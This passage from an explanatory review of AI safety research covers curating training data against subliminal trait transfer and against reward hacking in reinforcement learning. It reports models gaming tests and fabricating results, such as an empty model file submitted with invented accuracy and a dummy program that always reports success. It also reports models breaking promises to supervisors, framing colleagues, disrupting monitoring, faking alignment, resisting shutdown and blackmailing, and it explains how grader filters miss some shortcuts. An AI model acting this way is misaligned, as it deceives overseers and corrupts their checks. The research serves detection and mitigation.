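Gisler and colleagues also recommend recording where data came from, so that if a teacher turns out to have a bad trait, the developer can find everything it wrote and have another model answer those prompts. These records matter over several generations of models, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a love of owls faded only slowly along a chain of ten students, each taught by the one before. If nobody kept records, the developer may still be able to identify the teacher, because *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce their teacher's habits of sentence structure.

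Reading the data is less dependable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of them predicted the side effect in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent, so developers could have a model check new data before using it. Ye and colleagues also cite a case outside experiments, in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

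Preference data is easier to inspect because each prompt has a better and a worse response. Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that most consistently separate the two, so a developer can decide which ones the model should learn. Using this method, they found that training on Olmo 3's preference data made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

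Most defences against subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a method that doesn't. The developer has one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each, and records how the parameters change. The tasks need different abilities, so the parts of the change that reflect those abilities should vary a lot between datasets. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in every change at about the same strength.

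The method therefore looks for the direction that is most consistent, not the largest:

trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change

The matrix S records how much the changes vary from one dataset to another, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions that vary most. When the trait and the ability vary independently, this divides each average by its variance. The table gives an invented example with three datasets.

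| Part of the change | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Task ability | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

In the plain average, ability outweighs the trait by six to one. After the division, the trait outweighs ability by about 89 to one.

To find out what the direction represents, the developer amplifies it and reads what the model writes. In experiments on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, the altered model began to mention the preferred animal in answers to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction then suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance.

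The calculation always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so a person still has to interpret the result. The calculation also assumes that the trait is about equally strong in every dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less worrying, since student models won't show it reliably. Gemini's tendency to blackmail people is a reason to doubt this. That tendency depended heavily on role play, so it might well have been uneven across datasets on different tasks, but it was still strong enough to show up in a test.

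## Does curation reach behaviour learned by reinforcement learning?

A developer can't filter the text for reinforcement learning in advance, because the model writes it during training. Even if the developer removes every example of cheating from the earlier data, the model could still learn to cheat if it tries cheating once and the grader (the program or second model that scores its responses) rewards it. Exploiting a weakness in the scoring to get a high score, instead of doing the task, is called reward hacking.

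### How a rare shortcut takes over

The basic algorithm is called the policy gradient. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the reward for that response. Training moves the parameters in the direction

∇J = average of [r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

where the average runs over responses the model has written itself. The second factor is the direction that makes a response more likely, just as in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is therefore like fine-tuning a model on its own responses, with each one weighted by its reward.

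Suppose a model has two options on a coding task. An honest attempt passes the tests 20 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.2. A shortcut that makes the test program quit early and report success always earns 1. If p is the probability of the shortcut and a single parameter sets its log-odds, the formula becomes

∇J = p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.2)

This is positive, so training always makes the model more likely to take the shortcut. The increase is slow at first because the model rarely tries the shortcut, but each success makes another attempt more likely. The table shows the progression if the model initially takes the shortcut once in a thousand attempts and the parameter moves by exactly ∇J at each step.

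| Training steps | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 630 | 0.2% |
| 1,130 | 1% |
| 1,270 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 99% |

A developer who checked after 1,130 steps would see one shortcut in a hundred responses and might not worry. Real algorithms rescale the rewards, which changes how fast a shortcut spreads. They also sample a limited number of responses, so a shortcut that never appears in those samples can't become more common.

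The takeover can be much faster in practice. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to exploit a loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and then did so 79 per cent of the time when tested.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models for the same behaviour, using tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, took a shortcut 0.6 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. In one case, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. The two DeepSeek models share their architecture and pretraining, but their post-training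 differs in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Does cheating lead to worse behaviour?

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also became misaligned more broadly and misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Some models first learned about possible cheats from synthetic documents, and others read about them in the prompt. Anthropic then trained all of them on coding tasks it had used for its real models, with tests that the cheats could fool.

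Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that this misconduct included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the models more varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried it with two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models. When the models knew the cheats only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did. In the four Olmo runs, the average rate of misaligned behaviour was between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent. Much of this came from a single test, in which the models framed a colleague in 15 to 65 per cent of cases.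 They gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 4 per cent of the time.

The researchers also trained control models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less certain for the smaller one, because its control had also become more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found.

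Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct in models that learned to cheat during training. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied coding tasks, and both models found cheats without being told about any. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that reported success whether or not the tests passed. Yet both models scored about the same as before training on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests, with rates of misaligned behaviour close to zero on nearly all of them. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil, in the hope that disobedience would make them behave worse, did not change this.

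These two models are not immune, since both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples instead. One possible explanation is that the synthetic documents teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which it may associate with a malicious character. A model that only finds many different tricks during training may not make that connection. If this is right, curating the training documents about reward hacking could limit broad misalignment, though it would not stop the reward hacking itself. But Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too weak, and no one has compared the two kinds of training on the same model and tasks.

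### Learning to please the grader

Besides specific tricks, a model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that, which is called reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AIs behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. They had to include two parties with opposite wishes because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted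 the same thing.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
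|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared advantageous. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved it.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed little. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some of the other tests. The tests used versions of o3 from before its safety training, not the model that OpenAI released.

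The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026) tried the same method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). OpenAI probably trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, so both results could be right.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to explore when to expect reward-seeking. Its main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer spreads a fixed number of training responses over 100 different tasks instead of one. A trick that works on only one task now gets a hundredth of the practice, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. This requires reward-seeking to earn more reward on average than the alternatives, and to carry over between tasks at least as well as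 ordinary skills do. The post presents these as assumptions that still need testing.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results are some evidence against the hypothesis. Their tasks were varied, but the models seemed to learn a set of cheats rather than a general drive for reward. In a new maze task, for example, the models could have found and exploited the file that set the reward, but they seldom looked for it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such disputes. Whether the hypothesis holds matters for curation because developers normally use varied tasks to make models more capable.

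### Gemini's traits came from earlier stages

If reinforcement learning shaped most of a model's behaviour, curating the text used in earlier training would achieve little. To test whether it does, Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, with the same data used for the real products. It compared the results with the finished models, which had gone through every training stage.

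The two kinds of model behaved very similarly. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and 50,000 real prompts from users. They also covered reward hacking, in a task where the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat the script that timed it. The researchers had not expected the two kinds of model to be so similar. They warn against applying the result to other companies' models and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

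The result shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model's behaviour largely unchanged, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless when graders are easy to fool. It also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the original source of some traits, since a teacher model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning could pass the habit on through supervised fine-tuning.

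### Curating tasks and graders

Developers can remove or repair tasks with exploitable tests. In one task that Thaman studied, o3 was supposed to search a large log file but copied the answers from a folder it found. When Thaman made that folder inaccessible, o3 did the work honestly. Across the benchmark, such repairs lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, and the models solved as many tasks as before. However, Thaman tested models that had already been trained, so the experiment shows only that models cheat less when they have fewer opportunities. It doesn't show whether training on repaired tasks would make them less inclined to cheat.

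Golechha and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained control models with the cheats disabled. In the experiments where the prompt described the cheats, most models trained with working cheats were more likely than their controls to frame a colleague or disrupt monitoring. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that preventing cheating prevented the wider misconduct. Together, these results are good reason to screen tasks, although the benefit varied a lot between models.

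When a developer can't find every loophole in advance, software can check the model's responses during training. *Steering RL Training* describes two versions of this. One penalises responses suspected of cheating, and the other leaves them out of the update, which amounts to filtering the training data as the model generates it.

The policy gradient shows how accurate the second kind of filter has to be. If it catches a share R of the shortcuts in the earlier example, the shortcut's average contribution falls from 1 to 1 − R. The shortcut stops growing only if this is below the honest attempt's average reward:

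1 − R < 0.2, so R > 80%

On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 5 per cent of the time, the filter would have to catch more than 95 per cent of shortcuts. Harder tasks are therefore riskier, which fits Thaman's finding that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. If every caught shortcut scores −1 instead of being left out, the average becomes 1 − 2R, and the requirement in the first case falls to just over 40 per cent. These figures assume that the filter misses shortcuts at random. If it always misses one kind, training will favour that kind, much as the chatbot trained on user ratings learned subtler manipulation that its filter let through.

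*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared filters and penalties with inoculation prompting in Qwen3-4B. It used a coding task, in which the model could overwrite the tests, and a medical conversation, in which flattery earned part of the reward. The best methods produced models that performed about as well as models trained where cheating was impossible.

Developers can also improve the grader. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to find responses that a grader overrated, and another to recognise such responses from the grader's internal activations. The second model then lowered the reward for suspicious responses during training. It also helped against kinds of cheating it had not been trained on. This was needed because the first model became more sycophantic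 after learning to cheat only on code.

Anthropic said in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misconduct. Its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the misalignment was, and it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

### Curating the starting model

The research group Geodesic focuses on the model as it enters heavy reinforcement learning, because the traits it already has affect which ones training strengthens. In the two-option example, a model that initially takes the shortcut once in 10,000 attempts needs about 12,500 steps to take it half the time, while one that initially takes it once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,270. Training data used before this stage could therefore make cheating rare enough that it doesn't become common before training ends, but with more training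 it eventually would unless the developer also fixed the grader.

Starting models also differ in how far cheating spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on one set of exploits, Qwen models used new exploits more often only when told to cheat, while gpt-oss models did so even without being told. Teaching a model good rules beforehand may offer limited protection. When Baines and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without written reasoning, earlier midtraining on the Charter had little effect.

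Flawless tasks and graders would stop rewarding shortcuts, but a model whose goal is to help the user would still get the same score as one whose goal is the score itself. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking at intervals during training, not only once the model is finished.
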